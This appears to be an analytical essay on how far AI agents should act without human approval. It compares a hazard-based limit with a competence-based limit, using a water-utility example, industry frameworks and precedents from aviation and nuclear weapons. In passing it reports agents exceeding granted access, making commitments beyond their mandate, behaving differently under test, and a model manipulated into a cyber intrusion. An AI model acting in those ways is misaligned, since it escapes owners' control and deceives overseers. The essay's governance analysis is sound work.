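# Setting the Limits of AI Autonomy by the Danger of What a System Can Reach

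## Competence, access, autonomy and authorisation

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or operating machinery, and chooses each next action itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a definition in which an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". Whoever deploys an agent must therefore decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. On one view, the danger of what the agent can affect should set that limit, even if the agent is so good at its job that approval might seem unnecessary.

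By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work in large teams in which some agents assign parts of a job to others. People cannot approve every step of work on that scale, so they have to choose which steps matter enough to need approval.

### A water utility

A hypothetical utility treats river water and pipes it to a town. It adds chlorine to kill microbes. Too little leaves people exposed to disease, and too much can make them ill. The utility wants an agent to do some or all of three jobs: reading the plant's sensors, drafting maintenance schedules for pumps and filters, and changing the chemical dose. It can run the agent on either of two models. Model A makes an error once in 100 actions, and Model B once in 10,000. Which jobs should each model do alone?

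Software for the dosing job already exists. In 2026 the start-up RLCore launched RLTune, a program that runs on top of a plant's existing control system and adjusts chemical dosing, pumps and air blowers by itself. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, RLTune first learns from a year or two of the plant's records and then keeps adapting as sensor readings come in. Martha White, a co-founder, argues that it does work operators have no time for, such as resetting a dosing rate every five minutes. The operator can still take over at any moment. Ganesh Rao, the chief executive, says this is because the operator knows when a big football game will increase the load on the system, which is information the software lacks.

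RLTune is a narrow program, but a general-purpose language model could attempt all three jobs. Government security agencies are wary of letting it. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners in six other countries note that language models typically work on the business side of such organisations, perhaps with data exported from the plant. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of machinery unless a person is in the loop. Their worked example of a suitable use is predicting when a generator needs maintenance, and the risk they name is replacing equipment too early.

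### Inside an agent

Anthropic's guide *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. Tools are the services the model can use, and the environment is where the agent runs, together with the files and systems it can access there. The meaning of "harness" varies a little. An engineering post from Anthropic defines it as the loop that calls the model and routes its requests to the right tool, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same way. Most tools require credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or accounts that identify the agent to other systems.

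At the water utility, each cycle of the loop would start with the harness passing the model its instructions and the latest sensor readings. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to raise the chlorine dose by five per cent. The harness turns that request into a command and sends it, with the agent's credential, to the plant's control system. The pump speeds up, the chlorine level changes, and the harness feeds the new sensor reading back to the model to start the next cycle. When people say that an agent "plans" or "decides", they are describing this behaviour. Reid and colleagues, for instance, use "planning" to mean producing outputs that would suggest planning if they came from a human.

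The model produces text, and the pump's dose changes only if other software carries out the request. An owner can therefore set limits at several points outside the model, but those limits can also fail. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

### Competence

Competence is how well and how reliably a system does a task, as shown by tests or by its record. A system can be capable of a task but unreliable at it. Reid and colleagues describe capability as success under given conditions and reliability as consistent success across repeated trials. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing organisation METR, presents a widely used measure that shows the difference. It estimates how long a task can be, counted in the time a human expert needs, before an agent's predicted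 success rate drops to a stated level. Early in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it was predicted to fail half the time on tasks of that length. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* warns against taking the figure literally because the tests contain few tasks that long.

Competence is also specific to a task. Reid and colleagues call the abilities of language-model agents "jagged". The agents are strongest in software engineering, where a program can check the output at once, and struggle more in fields such as law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner. The utility would learn rather little about how Model B handles chlorine from a record of one error in 10,000 maintenance schedules. For simplicity, the example assumes that each model's error rate holds for all three jobs, which favours both models.

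### Access and reach

Access covers the tools, data, credentials and machines that people have deliberately given a system. Reach is everything the system can affect, which can include things outside its access.

Computer security has a precise version of this distinction. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines permission as what a program may do to the objects it can use directly, and authority as all the effects it can cause, directly or through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read it without the permission. In a mailing-list exchange (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026), Karp gives a plainer example. If you have permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, you have the authority to make that update.

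Suppose the utility's agent can write only to the maintenance system, and the plant's software shuts down a chlorine pump whenever somebody opens a work order for it. The agent can then stop the chlorine by scheduling a repair, even though it has no dosing credential. Miller and Shapiro analyse only the effects that a system's rules allow. Reach also includes what an agent could do through a software flaw or by persuading a person. Some agents have already exceeded the access their owners gave them.

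The word "authority" can mislead in this literature because its meaning varies. Miller and Shapiro use it to mean actual effects. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations adopting agents, uses it to mean the permissions an organisation has granted, which is closer to what Miller and Shapiro contrast with authority.

### Action-space and autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without a person approving or supervising each step. It is easy to confuse with access, since owners tend to extend both as they come to trust an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes the two. It defines an agent's "action-space" as the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. It defines autonomy as the degree to which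 the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent has less autonomy if it must follow a detailed written procedure or get a person's approval for each payment.

IMDA illustrates this with four versions of a software-engineering agent. With a small action-space and little autonomy, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open one. With the same action-space and more autonomy, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything. With a large action-space and little autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. With a large action-space and a lot of autonomy, it can browse the web and write, test and deploy code on its own.

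The same combinations occur at the water plant. An agent that reads every sensor and investigates anything unusual has plenty of autonomy but a small action-space. If an agent has a dosing credential but must wait for the operator before every change, it has little autonomy and a large action-space. Action-space in IMDA's sense is close to access, and it leaves out effects such as a work order stopping a pump.

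Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, treats autonomy and granted authority as design choices, not fixed properties of the technology. Larsen compares a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and low authority, with a personal assistant that acts across someone's accounts, which needs far more scrutiny. If autonomy is a design choice, an owner can limit it even for a model that could work unsupervised.

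### Authorisation

Authorisation is permission for a particular action, given by someone entitled to give it, and is separate from the ability to perform the action. A dosing credential enables the agent to change the dose at three in the morning, but the shift supervisor decides whether it may do so on a given night. The World Economic Forum reports that organisations generally understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do in a given context.

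An agent can be both autonomous and authorised, because people can give permission in advance. Users of Anthropic's Claude applications can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. However, Reid and colleagues describe agents that make binding commitments beyond their current mandate, often because the software checked the mandate when the work began but not again when the agent acted.

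### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a function of how probable and how severe the harm is; *AI Hazard Management* (2023) takes both definitions from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if nobody ever mishandles it. To compare jobs for an agent, it helps to measure hazard by the harm that could follow if an action went wrong or someone misused it, however unlikely that is. Risk weights the harm by its probability. For agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives it as a product:

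risk = probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation

A violation here is an action that breaks the constraints set for the agent. Suppose every error is a violation and each model adjusts the chlorine pump every five minutes, the interval White mentioned, which is 288 times a day. Model A would err almost three times a day and Model B about once in five weeks. Model B therefore carries a hundredth of Model A's risk, but the hazard is identical because the pump can deliver the same overdose whichever model sends the command.

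A better model can still pose more risk if its job is more dangerous. Let *s* be the expected severity of an error in a maintenance schedule and *d* that of an error in dosing. Model A drafting schedules carries a risk of 0.01*s* per action, and Model B changing doses carries 0.0001*d*, so the risk from Model B is greater when *d* is more than 100 times *s*. A ratio above 100 is plausible, because a bad schedule might lead the utility to replace a pump too soon, while a bad dose might reach every tap in the town. However, *d* is an average that also includes the many dosing errors that would be trivial.

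Competence, access and the rest can each change while the things people confuse them with stay put:

| What changes | How it could happen at the utility | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The utility replaces Model A with Model B | Access, autonomy, hazard |
| Access | An engineer gives the agent a dosing credential | Competence, the rules on approval |
| Reach | A contractor links work orders to the pump controls | Access |
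| Autonomy | Operators stop approving each step | Competence, access |
| Authorisation | The supervisor withdraws permission for tonight's dose change | The agent's ability to make the change |
| Hazard | The utility fills the tank with a more concentrated chemical | Competence, access, autonomy |
| Risk | A worn sensor starts to feed the agent false readings | Hazard |

### Three answers

The ceiling on an agent's autonomy could be set in three ways. The hazard rule sets it by the danger of what the system can reach, which is close to the advice in the World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) to keep clear boundaries for human approval around tasks with higher consequences. The competence rule raises it as the agent demonstrates reliability, and the World Economic Forum leans towards this rule too when it recommends expanding an agent's authority on the basis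 of evidence. The third option is to cap autonomy everywhere, for the reason given in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025): safety concerns rise with autonomy itself, since steps that look safe one by one can combine into something harmful.

It makes some sense for one organisation to recommend both the competence rule and the hazard rule, because they give similar results over much of the plant. Either would let Model B draft schedules alone. The hazard rule would give Model A the same freedom, provided that no work order could shut a pump by itself, while the competence rule might hold Model A back until it made fewer mistakes. The rules disagree about whether Model B could ever earn the right to change the chlorine dose unsupervised, which the competence rule would allow after a long enough record and the hazard rule would rule out regardless of its record.

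Existing advice to utilities does not settle the matter, because it gives different reasons for the same caution. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because AI may be too unreliable and can fabricate information. Those reasons weaken as models improve. Water Today reports that David Torres, who manages AI products at the water-software company Xylem Vue, is similarly cautious because a single mistake can have serious consequences in a water system. That reason applies as strongly to Model B as to Model A.

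Nuclear weapons are the most developed case of separating ability from permission, because their designers had to aim for a weapon that would always explode on a legitimate order and never otherwise, even in a fire, a plane crash, a theft or the hands of a disobedient crew. Making the weapon less able to explode would have defeated its purpose, so engineers spent decades on devices and procedures that prevent a fully working weapon from exploding until it receives authorisation from outside.

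## The case for limiting autonomy by hazard

A water utility will probably change the model behind its agent several times before it changes its chlorine pumps, and people who favour the hazard rule start from that difference. An error rate describes one version of a model doing one kind of work, so the evidence for it is out of date once the supplier releases the next version. The most harm a pump can cause depends on its flow rate, the strength of the chemical and the size of the tank, and an engineer can calculate it before anybody installs an agent. In a payment system, the account balance and the transfer limit cap the loss from a bad instruction, whichever model sends it.

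In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) made stability one of three design principles for the company's rules on agents. They warn that levels of autonomy can become obsolete or misleading if they depend on particular models or benchmarks. Their own levels instead describe what an agent visibly does and who makes the decisions.

Competence is also hard to measure. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes counterparts in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand published guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies report that small changes in wording can alter an agent's results in a security evaluation, and that agents may behave differently during testing. They consider reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible" with today's methods.

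An error rate measured on ordinary work also doesn't account for attackers. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. Even if the agent had handled 10,000 honest invoices perfectly, the company would have learned nothing about the attack from that record. The loss would still have depended on how much money the agent could move.

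An assessment of hazard also goes out of date. The company in the scenario reviewed the agent's permissions only once, when it deployed the agent, and other agents later came to rely on its output. But the assessment becomes outdated when somebody changes the plant or its connections, and an owner can at least require people to report such changes.

### How much reliability a loss demands

Let *p* be the probability that an action goes wrong, *L* the average loss when it does, and *T* the largest expected loss per action that the owner will tolerate. The owner should allow the action only if

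*p* × *L* ≤ *T*, which means *p* ≤ *T*/*L*.

If the loss doubles, the acceptable error probability halves. The average number of actions between errors, 1/*p*, must be at least *L*/*T*, so the required reliability rises in proportion to the loss.

Suppose each job at the utility involves 10,000 actions a year, or a little more than one an hour, and the utility will tolerate an expected loss of $10,000 a year from each job. *T* is then $1 per action. Model A, which errs once in 100 actions, makes 100 errors a year. Model B, which errs once in 10,000, makes one. With some invented losses, the results are as follows:

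| Job | Average loss per error | Highest acceptable *p* | Errors allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting maintenance schedules | $50 | 1 in 50 | 200 a year | Passes | Passes |
| Changing the dose within a narrow band | $2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 a year | Fails | Passes |
| Changing the dose without limit | $1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 a century | Fails | Fails |

Model B would qualify for unlimited dosing if and only if it became 100 times more reliable. So far this is an ordinary risk calculation, and a supporter of the competence rule could accept all of it. The hazard rule and the competence rule give different answers in only two circumstances.

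Nobody knows *p*, so the owner has to use the lowest upper limit on it that the evidence supports, *u*, which can be much higher than the true value. The test becomes *u* × *L* ≤ *T*, so the agent may take on only jobs where *L* is at most *T*/*u*. If the utility's evidence shows only that a model errs less than once in 10,000 actions, the limit on *L* is $10,000 per error. Even if the model is far better than that, it may not take on a job with a higher average loss. Uncertainty about *p* therefore puts a ceiling on hazard. The ceiling rises slowly as evidence accumulates, because ruling out rarer errors takes more trials.

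The other circumstance is a loss that the owner will not accept at any probability. *T* is then zero for that loss, and no improvement in the model makes a difference. But people's error rates are not zero either, so anyone who holds this version of the rule needs some further reason to prefer that a person makes the decision.

### Versions of the rule

The Five Eyes agencies arrive at a hazard rule because they doubt that anyone can yet measure *p* for an agent. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. An agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move on to riskier work by itself. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies list resetting a system and deleting critical records among the actions that call for a human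 check.

However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which continuous evaluation helps determine when an agent's scope should grow. They advise caution until evaluation methods and standards mature, so better evidence about *p* would raise their ceiling.

Singapore's framework divides risk into the same two parts as the formula. IMDA lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure: how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can use external systems, how wide a range of actions it can take, and whether people can reverse those actions. Another five affect likelihood: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to external systems, reliance on an outside supplier, and the complexity of the whole system. None of the ten is the model's measured error rate, although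 IMDA recommends testing agents before deployment. IMDA treats autonomy as a likelihood factor because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. On that view, a fixed procedure lowers *p* even if nobody checks the result.

Reversibility matters because it reduces *L*. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. The utility can withdraw a bad maintenance schedule the next morning, but it can't recall water that has already left the plant.

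Burak Oktenli applies the same idea to military systems in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, which proposes tying a system's autonomy to how critical its target is. A system might gather more sensor data or reposition itself without approval. A loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds something to attack, would need a person's explicit authorisation to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. The system would also hand the decision to a person if its inputs appeared unreliable. US policy already requires human judgment over the use of force, but Oktenli argues that nothing in the systems themselves guarantees that anyone exercises that judgment before an action is complete.

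Oktenli supports this with a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers persuaded a capable model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and the model carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. A less competent model would have done less damage. Oktenli also warns that grading actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. The article is an argument about design and reports no trials.

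### ExxonMobil's two scales

The most detailed version comes from ExxonMobil. Zheng and colleagues grade an agent on two scales, one for what it is able to do and one for what the company allows it to do:

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | Carries out a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, while people take every action |
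| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Acts across a workflow under supervision |
| 4 | Completes an open-ended workflow when given only a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation | Makes operational decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which limits its autonomy, so a C3 agent can have at most A3 autonomy. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what mitigations exist. If the risk is too high, they lower the autonomy level until the risk is acceptable or they reach A1, where a person has full control. If even A1 is too risky, the company should not deploy the application without a redesign.

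The C scale rates agents' capability by the kinds of work they can do, with little regard to how often they get it wrong. Two models could both be C4 even if one makes 100 times as many errors as the other. Only the risk assessment takes reliability into account.

At A3, an agent's actions need a person's approval unless people can reverse them or have some other way of limiting the harm. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a shared code repository as reversible, because the repository keeps earlier versions, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. A dosing agent at the water plant is close to the second case, so at A3 it would need approval for each change, or something like a physical limit on the pump.

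One of the company's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in the data on a platform that collects live readings from drilling sensors. A supervising agent takes a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes parts of it to specialised agents. One locates the gap, another reads the logs to find the cause, and a third starts a "backfill" job to reload the missing data. Each specialised agent is C3, but together they can turn a broad goal into a plan and carry it out, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4.

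ExxonMobil runs the agent at A3. A bad backfill could corrupt downstream data, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste a lot of computing power, so a supervisor monitors the results and approves consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues write that the organisation would not accept A4 on a platform this important, "regardless of the agent's technical capabilities". They consider A3 safe enough because staff can check the output against the original data and undo the repairs. This reasoning is in some tension with the risk of unnoticed errors, since staff can undo a bad repair only if they notice it.

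A second system helps engineers go through about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. The reviewers rated it C3, and the company runs it at A2, so it only gives advice. Engineers cannot check its conclusions against an independent record, and if they install equipment of the wrong size down a well, they cannot undo the mistake.

Zheng and colleagues publish no error rates for either system and no comparison with a higher level of autonomy. The two cases show that a large company can apply the procedure, but not that it prevented any harm. Zheng and colleagues also note that an organisation could start a system like the data agent with a ceiling of A2 and raise it to A3 as the ability to undo changes improves and the organisation gains confidence in the system. That confidence presumably comes partly from the system's record.

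### Aircraft and laboratories

Engineers graded safeguards by consequence long before AI agents existed. Regulators' guidance for large passenger aircraft accepts a failure that would be catastrophic only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for failures one step less severe, and once in 100,000 for the step below that. The permitted probability rises by a factor of 100 with each step down in severity, which is an application of *p* ≤ *T*/*L*.

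Software is more difficult, because engineers usually cannot estimate such small failure rates for it. DO-178C, the standard that US and European regulators accept for aircraft software, instead assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst outcome its failure could cause. Level A software must meet 71 objectives for planning, development and testing, Level D software must meet 26, and Level E software has none to meet. Meeting these objectives does not justify claiming a particular failure rate. Because *p* is unknown, the standard requires more work where *L* is larger.

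But Level A software does act alone. On many airliners, computers adjust the control surfaces many times a second without a pilot approving each movement. Aviation is therefore a poor precedent for permanently denying dangerous systems autonomy, though it does support holding them to stricter standards. A defender of the hazard rule can reply that flight software is fixed and that engineers can trace its code back to written requirements, which nobody can do for the behaviour of a language model. That reply holds only while language models remain so hard to verify.

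Microbiology laboratories are a closer match. US health agencies recommend four biosafety levels, from level 1 for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill to level 4 for viruses such as Ebola. At level 4, scientists work through sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. They also need special training, but even a highly skilled virologist may not handle Ebola on an open bench. The rules mainly limit how far the effects of a mistake can spread, and the virologist can still make most decisions alone inside the containment.

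### Nuclear launch

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the clearest case in which governments have insisted on human control without making an exception for a sufficiently good machine. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

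Congress adopted a similar principle in Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year. The section, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in a May 2026 report for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all stated support for human control, in varying words.

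Donald Trump's talks with Xi in 2026 added less in writing. After their September summit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no commitment on nuclear launch. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Bessent's wording is broader than the 2024 statement and does not mention nuclear weapons. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. According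 to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Even the written commitments have gaps. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad agreement on human control but no clear definition of the actions it covers. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, calls the consensus encouraging but non-binding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he is more concerned about AI in intelligence, surveillance and conventional weapons systems. Errors by that AI could shape what a president believes about an attack, perhaps without the president knowing that AI was involved. This would not break a country's commitment to human control, because a person would still make the decision.

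It is also unclear how far the commitments rest on hazard. Shanahan's call for the precautionary principle in nuclear operations, where the standard for reliability is "absolute", is an argument from danger. But Shanahan also expects AI to equal or outperform people at more and more national security tasks, and still wants people to make launch decisions because machines lack qualities such as moral judgment. China's 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human beings to take ultimate responsibility, and the American statute refers to a president's decisions. These reasons concern who is entitled to decide, and would apply even if a machine made fewer mistakes than a person.

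The promise also required little of either country. Sullivan said neither was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Governments have accepted the hazard rule where they gave up almost nothing by doing so, which is weak evidence that they would keep to it if a rival gained an advantage by abandoning it.

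### Does the rule waste good systems?

Most work is not very dangerous, which limits how often the hazard rule makes an excellent agent wait for a person who may be worse at the job. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between programs, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

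The percentages count requests, not hours of work, so they may overstate the benefit. Dayos also puts access requests in the fully automated group on the grounds that staff can reverse them. That is only partly true, because an employee who gains access to the wrong files can copy them before anyone revokes that access.

For more dangerous jobs, the owner can often reduce the hazard. In the utility example, Model B failed the test for unlimited dosing but passed when the dose had to stay within a narrow band. A device that physically limits the pump would cut the average loss per error from $1 million to $2,000, and Model B could then work alone without becoming any more reliable. The rule therefore gives the utility a reason to invest in the pump as well as in a better model. Oktenli makes the related argument that military commanders will not use autonomous systems with confidence unless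 they can set limits on them, which would mean that limits make greater use possible.

If the owner cannot reduce the hazard, approval may still be worth its cost. Suppose each approval takes two minutes of an operator's time and costs $2. Unlimited dosing by Model B has an expected loss of $100 per action, so approval pays for itself if the operator catches at least 2 per cent of the errors. To bring the expected loss down to the utility's limit of $1, the operator would have to catch 99 per cent. For dosing within the narrow band, where Model B's expected loss is 20 cents per action, approval would cost more than it could save.

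The complaint is stronger when it concerns harm rather than money. If the utility's operators set the wrong dose once in 1,000 changes, they make ten times as many errors as Model B, and keeping the agent out of dosing would make the water less safe. A limit on autonomy does not require keeping it out, since Model B could propose each dose and leave the decision to an operator. But each dose would then have to wait for that decision, and the delay can be dangerous because water with too little chlorine also makes people ill.

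The rule costs more than it saves when a system errs rarely enough. If a successor to Model B erred once in a million actions, its expected loss from unlimited dosing would be $1 per action, or $10,000 a year, which is within the utility's tolerance. Approving every change would cost $20,000 a year and prevent at most $10,000 in expected losses. The utility would have reason to keep paying for approvals only if it doubted the error rate or considered poisoning the town unacceptable at any probability.

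## The case for limiting autonomy by demonstrated competence

The operators of a water plant can poison a town, and the town lets them run the plant because they have shown that they can do it safely. American states certify these operators in grades, with higher grades for larger or more complicated plants. Operators of US nuclear reactors must pass a written exam and a practical test, and each licence is valid only for the plant it names. US airline pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flying time. In each profession, the danger determines how hard it is to qualify, but people who qualify may do the dangerous work.

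People who favour the competence rule want to treat software the same way, because refusing a good system also does harm. If the utility's operators err ten times as often as Model B, leaving all 10,000 dose changes a year to them would cause about nine extra bad doses.

Waiting for a person can also be the more dangerous choice. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their automatic collision-avoidance systems instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who had noticed the danger late, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now require pilots to follow the automatic system if its instructions conflict with a controller's.

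The US Air Force has gone further with its F-16 fighters. If an F-16 is about to hit the ground, a computer takes over the controls without waiting for the pilot, who may have passed out. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Both systems do one narrow job, though, and their engineers could write down exactly when each should act. Giving a general-purpose language model the same authority would require different evidence.

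### Trust in stages

After passing an exam, surgeons gain independence in stages. Many hospitals use a scale that the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate developed. A trainee first observes a procedure, then performs it with a supervisor in the room, then with a supervisor on call, then alone, and finally supervises others. Supervisors decide separately for each procedure, so a trainee might remove an appendix alone while still needing help with a bowel operation.

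Staged trust applies this idea to machines. Permissions widen as a good record accumulates and narrow after a failure. Aviation regulators did this with twin-engine airliners, which once had to stay within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport in case an engine failed. In 1985 the US Federal Aviation Administration began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft whose engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours. In 1988 it began to allow 180 minutes if shutdowns occurred no more than about once in 50,000 hours. The regulator also examined the aircraft's design and the airline's maintenance.

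At the water plant, Model B could first calculate doses that nobody uses, and the utility could compare them with the operators' choices. Model B could then propose doses for an operator to approve. If operators hardly ever had reason to reject one, Model B could set doses alone within a narrow band, and later within a wider one. Until Model B acts alone, the utility can gather evidence while exposing the town to few of the model's mistakes. Zheng and colleagues point out that if a company keeps capability and permission separate, it can move an agent up or down in steps like these without reassessing the agent's abilities.

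However, a system's record at one stage doesn't fully predict how it will perform at the next. While an operator approves each dose and corrects the model's mistakes before they reach the water, the model mostly receives readings from a plant in good condition. Once it acts alone, its errors affect the readings it has to respond to.

### Capability thresholds

The companies that build the most advanced models also tie their rules to tested ability, but they respond to greater ability with stronger safeguards. In a typical safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, or the company can't rule that out, the company strengthens its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened security around Claude Opus 4 and added filters against requests for dangerous help with chemical,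 biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could give such help, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks with similar thresholds.

Anthropic has since revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, charges that version 3 of the policy abandoned a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). If Calvin is right, crossing a threshold still calls for stronger safeguards, but Anthropic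 has not committed to stopping when it lacks them.

A model that does better in tests gets more freedom under staged trust but more restrictions under a capability threshold. A company could apply both, because the utility cares how well a model doses chlorine and Anthropic cares whether it can help somebody make a weapon. But many abilities have both good and bad uses. A model that can maintain the plant's control software is probably also better at breaking into it, so greater competence can extend a model's reach and increase the hazard.

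### A probability limit for nuclear command

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, published on the defence website War on the Rocks, apply the competence view to the control of nuclear weapons. They argue that promising to keep a person in the loop guarantees little, because an AI system's error can spread unnoticed through a complicated warning network and operators may trust the system too much or too little. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes an extreme form of the problem Shanahan raised, in which AI does everything from reading the sensors to recommending a strike and the leader has no other information.

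Saltini and Pan want nuclear powers to agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year. Each country could meet the limit with any combination of people, AI and older equipment it chose.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators originally told operators which safety features to install. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they put more effort into estimating how likely each kind of accident was, and by 1986 they had a benchmark that a reactor should have a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares this kind of rule to requiring a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet, but letting the skydiver choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

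To test a command system against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree. They start with something going wrong and multiply its probability by the chance that each safeguard then fails. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system hallucinates evidence of an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that this happens once in ten years, that backup systems miss 1 in 100 such errors, that operators miss 1 in 100 of the rest, and that leaders act on 1 in 100 of the false warnings that reach them. The annual probability of an accidental launch is then

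0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in 10 million, so this one kind of error would use up the whole allowance. If the operators can see only what the AI shows them, they might miss half of the errors, and the probability would be 50 times higher. An event tree can take that into account, but only if the analysts know about it.

Saltini and Pan concede that these techniques cope poorly with human and organisational failings. They also accept that it may be impossible to reach confident figures, or that the lowest achievable probability may still be too high. They would keep layers of safeguards, and they want the US and China to build on, rather than replace, their commitment to human control. A numerical limit would also be hard to verify. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that inspectors could not confirm how a country uses AI in its nuclear forces, because a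 program's purpose is easy to disguise.

No country could confirm a figure of one in 10 million a year by waiting to see what happens. The same difficulty affects any system that must fail very rarely.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each action, and that the actions are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it completes *n* actions without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a long clean record would be unlikely. Statisticians therefore set the 95 per cent upper bound at the value of *p* for which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

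(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

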